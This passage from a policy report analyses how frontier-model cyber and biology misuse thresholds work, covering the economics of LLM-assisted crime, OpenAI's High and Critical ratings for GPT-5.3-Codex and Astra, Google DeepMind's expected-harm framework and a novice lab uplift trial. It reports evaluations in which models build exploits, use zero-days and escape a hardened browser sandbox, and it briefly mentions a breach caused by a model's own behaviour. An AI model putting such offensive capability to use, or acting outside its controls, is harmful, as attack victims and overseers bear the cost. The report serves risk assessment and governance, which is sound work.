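A model could also raise the profit from each victim. In one experiment, the researchers searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for anything a criminal could use. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, but almost a third of the items it flagged were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong. Without human help, it also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. The conventional scan cost about $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost $60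 to $100, so finding the extra passwords was profitable only if each was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers expected falling prices to make the attack profitable eventually.

The argument also implies that a model need not be very reliable. If one attempted exploit in ten fails because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the criminal loses about a tenth of the value. This seems right for attacks on scattered individuals who don't share information with each other. It is less convincing for attacks on a monitored company network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders and help them stop the next one.

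The paper supports its argument with demonstrations rather than recorded crimes, and its assessment of what models can do is out of date. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to help the best-equipped state attackers much, because the models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The tests of Astra described below make that assumption hard to maintain. However, the economic argument does not depend on it, and stronger models should increase the effect it describes.

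### When a faster step is not a removed bottleneck

Faster exploit development does not necessarily lead to many more attacks, because the rest of the operation still takes time. Suppose an operation takes a hacker 100 hours, and a model makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to eight and the other 20 are unchanged, so the operation now takes 28 hours. The hacker can run about 3.6 times as many operations as before. Even if the model did its part instantly, the remaining 20 hours would limit the hacker to five times as many operations as before.

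The general formula is:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here f is the share of the operator's time that the model affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a better component will speed up a whole machine. A developer assessing a model can therefore infer little about scale from a large speed-up on one task without also knowing how much of the operator's time that task takes.

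End-to-end automation matters because it brings f close to one. If the model needed no human time, the speed-up would equal s, and the operator's working day would no longer be the limit. But if a person still has to spend five of every 100 hours choosing targets and checking results, output can rise at most twentyfold. Other limits also take over, such as the cost of computing, the number of vulnerable targets, and the time needed to negotiate ransoms and launder the money.

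A developer who sees a model work alone has good reason to suspect that it could help attackers complete more operations, but has not yet measured the increase.

The word "removes" in OpenAI's threshold is also ambiguous. In the invented example from the previous part, if labour made up the whole cost of the obscure exploit, a 3.6-fold gain would reduce that cost from $20,000 to $5,600. The attack would then earn $4,400 instead of losing $10,000. Criminals would gain a new class of victims, even though the remaining 20% of the work would still limit how many operations each of them could run. The model would have removed no bottleneck on a strict reading of the threshold, but on a looser reading the high cost of labour was itself the bottleneck, and the model removed it for every target of this kind.

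### Google DeepMind's way of measuring the cost of an attack

To apply either reading, a developer needs to know where attackers spend their time and money. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out a method for identifying this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They list new risks from autonomous systems separately. Their main concern is that AI could make it much faster, cheaper or easier to carry out stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill.

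The method has four stages. The researchers first select a set of typical cyberattacks. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based partly on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Next they identify the bottlenecks in each type. They then design tests of how far a model reduces the effort needed to overcome those bottlenecks, considering the time taken, the success rate, the skill still required, and whether the model can repeat the task against many targets. Finally they run the tests and combine the results into a score for the change in effort.

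To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts estimated days of work and direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers converted the days into dollars. They called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. The last column below is this report's own calculation. It applies the speed-up formula to the average shares to give the most that output per dollar could rise if a model made that phase free.

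| Phase of attack | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Maximum rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization: preparing the malicious code | 36% | 9 of 13 | 1.6 times |
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 19% | 7 | 1.2 times |
| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 18% | 5 | 1.2 times |
| Exploitation: using the flaw to get in | 10% | 4 | 1.1 times |
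| Delivery: getting the code to the victim | 8% | 4 | 1.1 times |
| Command and control: directing infected machines | 6% | 3 | 1.1 times |
| Installation: gaining a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 | 1.0 times |

No single phase dominates the cost of an attack. A model that made both weaponization and reconnaissance free would let an attacker run about 2.2 times as many operations for the same money. If these estimates are roughly right, automating one phase would not produce a flood of elaborate attacks, which supports OpenAI's emphasis on automating the whole operation. OpenAI's other route, automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, looks weaker by this measure but stronger for attacks in which one exploit works on thousands of victims, because the attacker pays for the exploit once and the saving may make the whole campaign worthwhile.

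The 10% rule makes "bottleneck" testable but sets a demanding standard. In the earlier example, the accelerated work falls from 80 hours to eight, which is still 29% of the new 28-hour total. The model would have to do that work 36 times faster than before to bring its share down to 10%. Output would then be 4.5 times its original level, close to the maximum of five times. A developer who waited for the bottleneck to disappear by this definition would therefore act only after most of the possible gain had occurred.

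The survey's main weakness is its choice of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues selected cases with exceptionally high impact, many of them carried out by states, but the argument about scale is mostly about routine crime that attackers repeat many times. Including SolarWinds, a long espionage campaign against American agencies and companies, also raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. An equivalent survey of ordinary ransomware and fraud would be more useful for setting a scaling threshold.

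The researchers also tested an early model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 challenges. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale rather than giving them breakthrough abilities. But they report only the model's success rates on these puzzles and a chart of where costs might fall, not how many attacks one operator could run with and without the model. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026, does not mention throughput either. The company therefore has a method for studying scale, but its published threshold does not require it to use that method.

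### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that this programming model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. Attackers had to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from end to end, and perform consistently enough to "scale damage and/or avoid discovery". It gave each skill its own test:

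- **Finding exploits.** The model attempted professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, and OpenAI measured whether at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **Consistency.** In CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their code. OpenAI used 34 challenges and measured how often a single attempt succeeded. The new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%.
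- **End-to-end attacks.** In OpenAI's cyber range, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's bar on all three. Consistency is the closest of the three to a measure of scale, because an attacker who succeeds nearly every time can move on to the next target and leaves fewer failures for defenders to notice. Yet the two models' consistency scores differed by only three points, and OpenAI called them comparable, although it had judged the earlier model too inconsistent for High. The clearest improvement was in the cyber range, where one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass, so that result shows the model could complete an attack but not that it could do so repeatedly.

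OpenAI acknowledged other limits of its tests. Its cyber range had no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. Flaws in web applications are less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems, and capture-the-flag exercises do not include the coordination needed to turn one exploit into a campaign. It therefore called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

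Irregular, an outside company, also tested the model. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2 succeeded in 100% in a different test set-up. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which involve long, multi-stage operations. This was evidence that the model could not automate attacks end to end, and it helps explain why OpenAI described the rating as a precaution.

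OpenAI's threat model narrows the threshold further. It focuses on sustained campaigns that could cause systemic damage, in which AI might reduce "human, temporal, or cost bottlenecks", and separates these from conventional abuse such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. This focus makes sense for a company that wants to prevent catastrophes, but those ordinary crimes make up much of the existing activity that a model could multiply, and the economic argument is strongest for them. A model that made thousands of obscure programs worth attacking might therefore fit the wording of the High threshold even though most of the resulting crime fell outside the threat model OpenAI uses to apply it.

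### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Within seven months, OpenAI had given a model the higher rating. The framework's guideline at the Critical level is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI first could not rule out this level for Astra, it paused internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

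OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working exploits, and it scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text, and it used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

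These results are strong evidence of new exploits against protected software, which the Critical level covers. It is a matter of judgement whether they extend to "many" critical systems, since OpenAI's post describes only a few in detail.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten operations at least once. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level of difficulty, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI's experts did see successful attacks on targets they described as hardened. Both accounts can be true because neither term has an agreed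 definition, but the difference is a concern for a threshold that depends on hardened targets.

Neither company measured scaling directly, but both reported results related to cost. OpenAI found that Astra needed less text to build exploits, and Irregular found that Astra's successful runs would be substantially cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, if both models were priced the same per unit of text. This comparison does not show how Astra's cost compares with a human team's, how many targets one operator could handle, or which tasks humans would still have to do. OpenAI did not need this information for the Critical rating, since a model can reach that level without increasing the number of attacks. The information mattered more for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the High threshold is explicitly about scaling.

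A direct test of operational scaling would give experienced operators fixed hours, a fixed budget and a long list of practice targets, then count how many they compromised with and without the model. The test would need active defenders who learn from earlier attempts. It would be expensive, and the result would depend heavily on the targets chosen. Without such a test, a developer can still use autonomy, consistency and cost as warning signs, as OpenAI did, but has to estimate their combined effect on scale.

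### The announced rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no date for the rewrite mentioned earlier. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought the existing document no longer fitted the systems it was building, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by December 1.

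The changes OpenAI has described so far mostly concern the control of its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safety reviews at each stage from training to public release, along with stronger isolation and monitoring. These measures respond to the breach of Hugging Face, in which the danger came from the model's behaviour. They do not clarify what it means to remove a bottleneck for a human attacker.

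A more recent proposal is less directly tied to either novice uplift or operational scaling. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on AI capability across companies, based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may help track general progress, but it does not directly measure who could carry out an attack or how many they could run, so developers would still need separate criteria for misuse.

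## Where the two criteria disagree, and thresholds set by expected harm

The novice-uplift and operational-scaling criteria often agree, because a model that can run a difficult attack by itself will help both novices and experts. When they disagree, the better criterion under the harm formula introduced earlier depends largely on who is already causing the harm.

### One example with opposite rankings

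This example uses invented figures to compare a danger like cybercrime, where many attackers are active and often succeed, with one like a biological weapon, where hardly anyone tries and almost nobody succeeds. It assumes that every successful attack does the same damage and that defenders do not change their behaviour.

| Danger and group | Willing people | Attempts per person per year | Chance of success | Successes per year |
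|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-like, novices | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Cyber-like, experts | 200 | 10 | 20% | 400 |
| Weapon-like, novices | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.001% | 0.0005 |
| Weapon-like, experts | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.0005 |

The figure of 0.1 experts is an average. It could mean that one expert is willing in only one year out of ten. An attempt rate of 0.05 means one attempt every 20 years on average.

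One model might make novices 20 times as likely to succeed without helping experts, while another might let experts make five times as many attempts without helping novices.

| Danger | Successes per year without either model | With the model that helps novices | With the model that scales experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-like | 410 | 600 | 2,010 |
| Weapon-like | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.003 |

In the cyber-like case, having the experts make more attempts adds 1,600 successful attacks a year, while helping the novices adds 190. In the weapon-like case, helping the novices does more harm. It raises the frequency of attacks from one in 1,000 years to about one in 95 years, while more attempts by the experts would raise it to one in 333 years.

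The ranking reverses because each model multiplies what a group already achieves:

**added successes = the group's current successes × (multiplier − 1)**

Making novices 20 times as effective adds 19 times their current number of successes, and giving experts five times as many attempts adds four times theirs. Helping novices is therefore worse whenever they already have more than 4/19, or about a fifth, as many successes as the experts. This is true in the weapon-like case, where the two groups have the same number of successes, but not in the cyber-like case, where novices have only a fortieth as many as experts.

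This also explains why, in the earlier biological example, doubling the experts' attempts did more harm than making graduates ten times as effective. The graduates started with only a fiftieth as many successes as the experts.

The most important input is the number of willing people. Novices outnumber experts by 50 to one in the cyber-like case and by 10,000 to one in the weapon-like case, which makes novices matter more, relative to experts, for weapons. Attempt rates add to this difference, since an expert hacker makes ten times as many attempts as a novice, while expert and novice weapon-makers try equally rarely. Experts' advantage in success rate is much larger for weapons, but this only partly offsets the other two effects.

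The weapon-like result is also sensitive to the assumed number of willing experts. If the average were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the two models would add almost the same number of attacks.

The rankings could also change if novices' and experts' successful attacks did different amounts of damage. In the cyber-like case, helping novices would be worse only if a novice's successful attack did more than eight times as much damage as an expert's, and an expert's probably does more. In the weapon-like case, the ranking would reverse if an expert's successful attack did just under five times as much damage as a novice's. This is more plausible, because an expert might produce a more dangerous agent.

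Defenders would also respond to a surge of cyberattacks. But even if they halved the experts' success rate, there would still be 1,010 successes a year, well above the 600 from helping novices. Weapon attacks in this example are so rare that defenders would have little chance to learn from them.

### What each criterion would conclude

A model can help novices, help experts scale up their operations, do both or do neither. For each case, the table shows whether the model meets each criterion and how many attacks result.

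| Model | Novice-uplift criterion | Operational-scaling criterion | Cyber-like successes per year | Weapon-like successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices only | Crossed | Not crossed | 600 | 0.0105 |
| Scales experts only | Not crossed | Crossed | 2,010 | 0.003 |
| Does both | Crossed | Crossed | 2,200 | 0.0125 |
| Does neither | Not crossed | Not crossed | 410 | 0.001 |

The table assumes developers interpret both criteria loosely. In the weapon-like case, the model raises a novice's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000. A company that required novices to succeed "reliably", as Amazon does, would conclude the model had not crossed the threshold. A trial with 100 novices in each group would almost certainly record no successes in either. Testers who looked only for finished weapons could therefore miss the most harmful change in the weapon-like case. To detect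 it, they would have to measure progress on intermediate steps and estimate the rest.

Whether the expert-scaling model meets OpenAI's criterion also depends on how strictly the word "removes" is read. On a strict reading, a fivefold increase in attempts might not be enough, because some limit on the experts' output remains.

A model could be dangerous without helping novices or letting experts attempt more attacks. If it raised expert hackers' success rate from 20% to 60%, successful attacks would rise from 410 to 1,210 a year. A developer could interpret the scaling criterion broadly enough to cover this, because experts would need a third as many attempts for each success. Thresholds for new capabilities, such as OpenAI's Critical level, would cover it only if the improvement came from something new.

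One simple solution is to apply safeguards when a model meets either criterion. This would cover the first three models in the table, and a developer could test for each criterion separately. But it would treat 190 and 1,600 extra cyberattacks as equally good reasons to act. It would also leave open how large an increase has to be before it counts.

### Judging by added harm, whatever the route

Under an expected-harm threshold, a developer applies safeguards if the model increases expected harm by too much. The attackers' skill and the number of their attempts matter only as inputs to the harm formula.

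Google DeepMind has come closest to adopting this position. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures this added harm against a world without generative AI. It does not specify who the attacker is, how many attacks there must be or how much cheaper they must become.

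Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons also refers to added expected harm, but it covers only help to actors with low to medium resources. Help to a well-funded team does not count, however much harm it adds. In cyber, and in an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people, the company judges by harm regardless of the actor.

"Severe scale" could describe either a single attack or the total harm from all attacks. If each success in the cyber-like example costs its victim $100,000, scaling the experts adds $160 million of damage a year, although no single attack is severe. The reference to "high impact" attacks suggests that each event has to be serious, in which case the $160 million would not count. The framework, unlike OpenAI's, does not put a figure on "severe", so the calculation has no stated cut-off under either reading.

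Meta's cyber thresholds are more concrete because they describe outcomes, such as the compromise of a corporate network. Testers can check whether the model achieves one of these outcomes, and they don't need to estimate how many people would want to try.

An outcome threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, depends on whether the model would *uniquely* enable the outcome. None of the four invented models makes anything possible that was impossible before, because experts already succeed sometimes in both cases. A company that applied the word strictly would therefore conclude that a model that caused 1,600 more cyberattacks a year did not reach the threshold. Meta's wording for fraud partly avoids this problem by mentioning scale. An outcome threshold works best when one occurrence would be a catastrophe and nobody can yet cause it.

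### How Google DeepMind's cyber threshold changed

Google DeepMind used both of the older criteria before it turned to expected harm. The table summarises each version of its cyber thresholds.

| Version | What a model must do to reach a critical cyber level | Type of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Novice uplift |
| 1.0, May 2024 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Operational scaling |
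| 2.0, February 2025 | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Cost reduction for any actor |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Drastically cut the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security | Operational scaling |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Add expected harm at severe scale by helping with high-impact attacks | Expected harm |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as version 3.0 | Expected harm |

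The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched each criterion to a different bottleneck. People with limited expertise could already attack badly protected organisations, so the company worried that automation would make those attacks cheap enough to carry out at scale. Attacks on important targets still required great expertise, so the company worried that AI would help amateurs carry them out. This division fits the harm formula, because labour limits attacks on easy targets and skill limits attacks on hard ones.

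In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) no longer mentioned amateurs in its cyber thresholds. For high-impact attacks, it now reasoned that "fairly well-resourced" actors might attack critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure more often if each attack cost less. The company had shifted its focus from who could carry out a severe attack to how often such attacks might happen.

A tenfold cut in cost is a demanding standard. In Google DeepMind's survey of thirteen famous attacks, the cost was spread across seven phases. Based on each phase's average share, a model would have to eliminate the cost of at least five phases to cut the total tenfold. The hypothetical model that lets experts make five times as many attempts, presumably for the same money, cuts the cost of each attempt only fivefold, so it would miss the threshold despite adding 1,600 successful cyberattacks a year.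 Conversely, a tenfold saving might do little harm if almost nobody wanted to use it.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced both cyber levels with the current one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and protection, and that it will continue to apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It does not explain the change to the cyber threshold in particular.

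Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both had a level for cheap, automated attacks on poorly protected organisations, but the change left versions 3.0 and 3.1 without one. Perhaps the company decided that such attacks were not severe enough, which would fit the explanation Flynn and her colleagues gave.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These could have filled the gap, but the company set them only for CBRN weapons and for models that might evade human control. It says it may add others later.

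The company has also taken defence into account since version 2.0, which argued that cybersecurity might improve as models did. The net harm from a stolen model was therefore unclear, and very strict protection against theft might not be worth the loss to innovation. Version 3.0 repeated the argument and referred to automated defence and "social adaptation". Version 3.1 kept it but recommended somewhat stronger security, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Including defence is right in principle, but none of these versions estimates how quickly defenders would adapt, or whether small organisations targeted by scaled-up crime could afford to adapt.

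### What Google DeepMind measures in practice

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the expected-harm wording two months after adopting it. According to the report, the new method assesses real-world harm more directly than the old one, which focused mainly on a model's capability in isolation.

For cyber, the company still relied on cost. It combined expert estimates of the cost of past attacks, similar to those in the survey described earlier, with estimates of how much of each attack phase AI could foreseeably automate. It then tested Gemini 3 Pro on challenges designed for experienced professionals to learn how much the model might reduce attackers' costs on average.

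Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the existing set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt out of 10 to 200 succeeded. This took the model past the alert threshold, an earlier warning level that prompts closer study. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete multi-stage attack, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

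This is good evidence that the model could not replace a team of attackers, but weaker evidence about expected harm, because a team can use the model for individual steps and do the rest itself. The company's account of its cyber tests does not estimate how many extra attacks the model might cause, how many people would carry them out or how much damage they would do. The threshold refers to harm, but the published evidence is about capability and cost, so the experts who reviewed the results had to use their own judgement to infer the likely harm.

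The new definition may have changed the outcome in biology and chemistry. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons under the old definition, and the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level until further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a test of laboratory knowledge and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it did not reach the alert threshold under the new definition.

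Google DeepMind said the updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. The old alert threshold, whose underlying definition concerned help with dual-use scientific protocols, may well have been too sensitive, but the new one may be too lax. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the report does not include the harm estimates behind the decision. The company continued to apply safeguards in this area as a precaution.

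The same report describes a real case of a model that mainly saves people time. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time on questions about chemical and biological risks, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. The company's own tests also found that most of the uplift was saved time. The company judged that this would not add expected harm at severe scale, because the model's answers lacked detail and contained little new information. An expected-harm threshold can count time savings, but a developer can still decide that they are too small to matter.

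Later Gemini models came closer to the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the company's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but remained between the alert and critical levels. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi writes that the company could not rule out that this newer model had reached several thresholds. He welcomed the safety report's length of 217 pages but complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

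### Whether such uncertain estimates can bind a company

A threshold constrains a company only if other people can tell when a model has crossed it. This is difficult when the threshold is based on expected harm, because so many of the inputs are guesses. Google DeepMind calls its harm estimates for CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain", since there is little historical data. It does not estimate the harm from models that could automate AI research, because it considers those dangers too abstract and novel. It sets its thresholds for these models by overall judgement instead.

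To decide which of the two models in the invented example is worse, a developer needs six estimates: how many people are willing, how many attempts they make and how likely they are to succeed, for both novices and experts. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, and the errors are independent, some of them cancel out and the comparison is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5 (two to the power of √6). If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranking above would be right about 90% of the time in the cyber-like case and 82% of the time in the weapon-like case.

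If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, those figures fall to about 65% and 61%, not much better than chance. Estimating the absolute level of harm is harder still. With errors of that size, the added risk from helping novices in the weapon-like case could plausibly be anywhere from one attack every two years to one every 5,700 years, a range wide enough for a company to justify almost any decision.

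Supporters of thresholds based on expected harm can reply that the other criteria depend on the same guesses. A company that sets a novice threshold for biological weapons has in effect assumed that willing experts are very rare or that a model would help them little. A company that sets a scaling threshold for cyberattacks has assumed that capable attackers are numerous and short of time. If the assumption is wrong, the company will have a clear threshold that measures the wrong thing. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people criticise it.

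Google DeepMind replies that rough estimates can still help a company decide which scenarios deserve most attention. This is convincing when the differences between scenarios are large. The Frontier Model Forum also advises companies to include estimated impact in their cyber threat scenarios. Estimates are likely to be better for cyber than for biology, because cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to count them. The method is therefore likely to be weakest for biology, where a single event could do the most damage.

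The uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out, after allowing a safety margin, that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model might have reached it. Anyone arguing that the model is safe therefore has the burden of proof. Outsiders cannot tell from this policy how large the margin is.

A developer could also choose its thresholds by expected harm and then write them in terms that testers can measure. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose a company will accept up to 25% more successful cyberattacks and up to twice as many weapon attacks. The harm formula then gives a limit for each group, assuming the model changes only that group.

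| Danger | Largest acceptable rise in novices' chance of success | Largest acceptable rise in experts' attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-like | About 11 times | About 1.3 times |
| Weapon-like | 3 times | 3 times |

In the cyber-like case, the company could tolerate a large improvement among novices but hardly any increase in the experts' output. A model that helped both groups would need lower limits, since the two effects add up. Testers could check these limits without agreeing on the amount of harm in the world, and the company could revise them openly if it learned there were more willing attackers than it had thought. The tenfold cost reduction in version 2.0 was a somewhat clear threshold in this way, but the company did not publish a calculation to justify choosing ten.

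This seems the most defensible use of expected harm, because it keeps the reasoning about damage and gives outsiders something to check. A company still has to say how much additional harm it would accept. Google DeepMind does not name an amount, and says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Even after a model reaches a critical level, the company may release it if it considers the remaining risk acceptable, given the safeguards, the number of users and the history of attempted misuse. It may also consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker protection. The threshold uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, but the comparison that informs the release decision can change as competitors offer new models. The risk creep that a fixed baseline prevents could therefore return when the company decides on release.

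*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", a distinction the framework does not explain. It also calls for better reasons for the choice of thresholds and more detail on how the company will assess the overall level of risk.

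These ambiguities may also matter legally. The commentary notes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate frameworks to meet their obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, while Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single document. The commentary tentatively welcomes the single document because it considers separate frameworks unnecessary. But if Google DeepMind also uses that document to meet its legal obligations, regulators will have to work out what the company means by "severe" too.

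## What controlled tests show about novices and automation

Researchers can test the claims behind both criteria, that a model brings beginners to expert results and that it can carry out operations without skilled labour. The best evidence on novices is from biology, and it is mixed. The evidence on automation is from cybersecurity, where models now complete simulated attacks that no model could finish at the start of 2026.

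### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that has the model or a control group that doesn't. If participants could choose, the most capable might prefer the model, and the researchers would mistake their ability for the model's effect.

In the two biology trials described below, the control group could use the internet but not language models. This baseline is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so the trials also cannot show how much a new model adds over last year's model.

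Researchers should also decide which result counts as success (the end point) before they see the data, because anyone who measures twenty outcomes will probably find one that looks impressive by chance.

The last requirement is statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power is a serious problem when success is rare. If 6.6% of novices can finish a task without a model, and a model doubles that figure, researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With fewer people, they could easily miss the doubling and report finding no difference.

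### Novices in a real laboratory

The 6.6% comes from the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so many roughly fitted OpenAI's definition of a novice.

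The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had the same fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

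The main outcome was completing all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling genetic material and producing a virus). Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models ranges from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one. Five people in the control group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The models would have had to roughly triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power.

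The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though the statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the central sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.3 times. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so the results are more a reason to run another trial than findings to rely on.

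The clearest sign of help came in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that analysis excluded 25 people after random assignment, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps. At all but one step, the share of people who reached it was larger in the group with models.

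A model can help many more people succeed at the early steps with little effect on how many finish. Suppose 55% of people succeed at the first of three tasks, 40% at the second and 30% at the third, independently. Then 6.6% complete all three. If a model raises only the first figure, to 69%, then 8.3% complete all three, or about one extra person in a group of 77. Something like this may have happened in the trial. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often made mistakes in the next task, which required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

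Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This fits the argument that much laboratory skill is tacit, because videos show how people use their hands. Over the weeks, participants with access to models grew less convinced that the models helped, while those without access grew more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a laboratory and the right materials, so they did not test whether a model helps someone acquire either. But participants had only 156 hours each, far less than the year that Anthropic allowed its imagined attacker in 2025. The models tested are also more than a year old. A later model that chose materials correctly could remove the obstacle that seems to have held participants back, and people have since had more practice at getting useful answers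 from these systems. The trial is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made novices into competent virologists, but it is not a sound basis for clearing a model released in late 2026.

### Why novices do better at a computer

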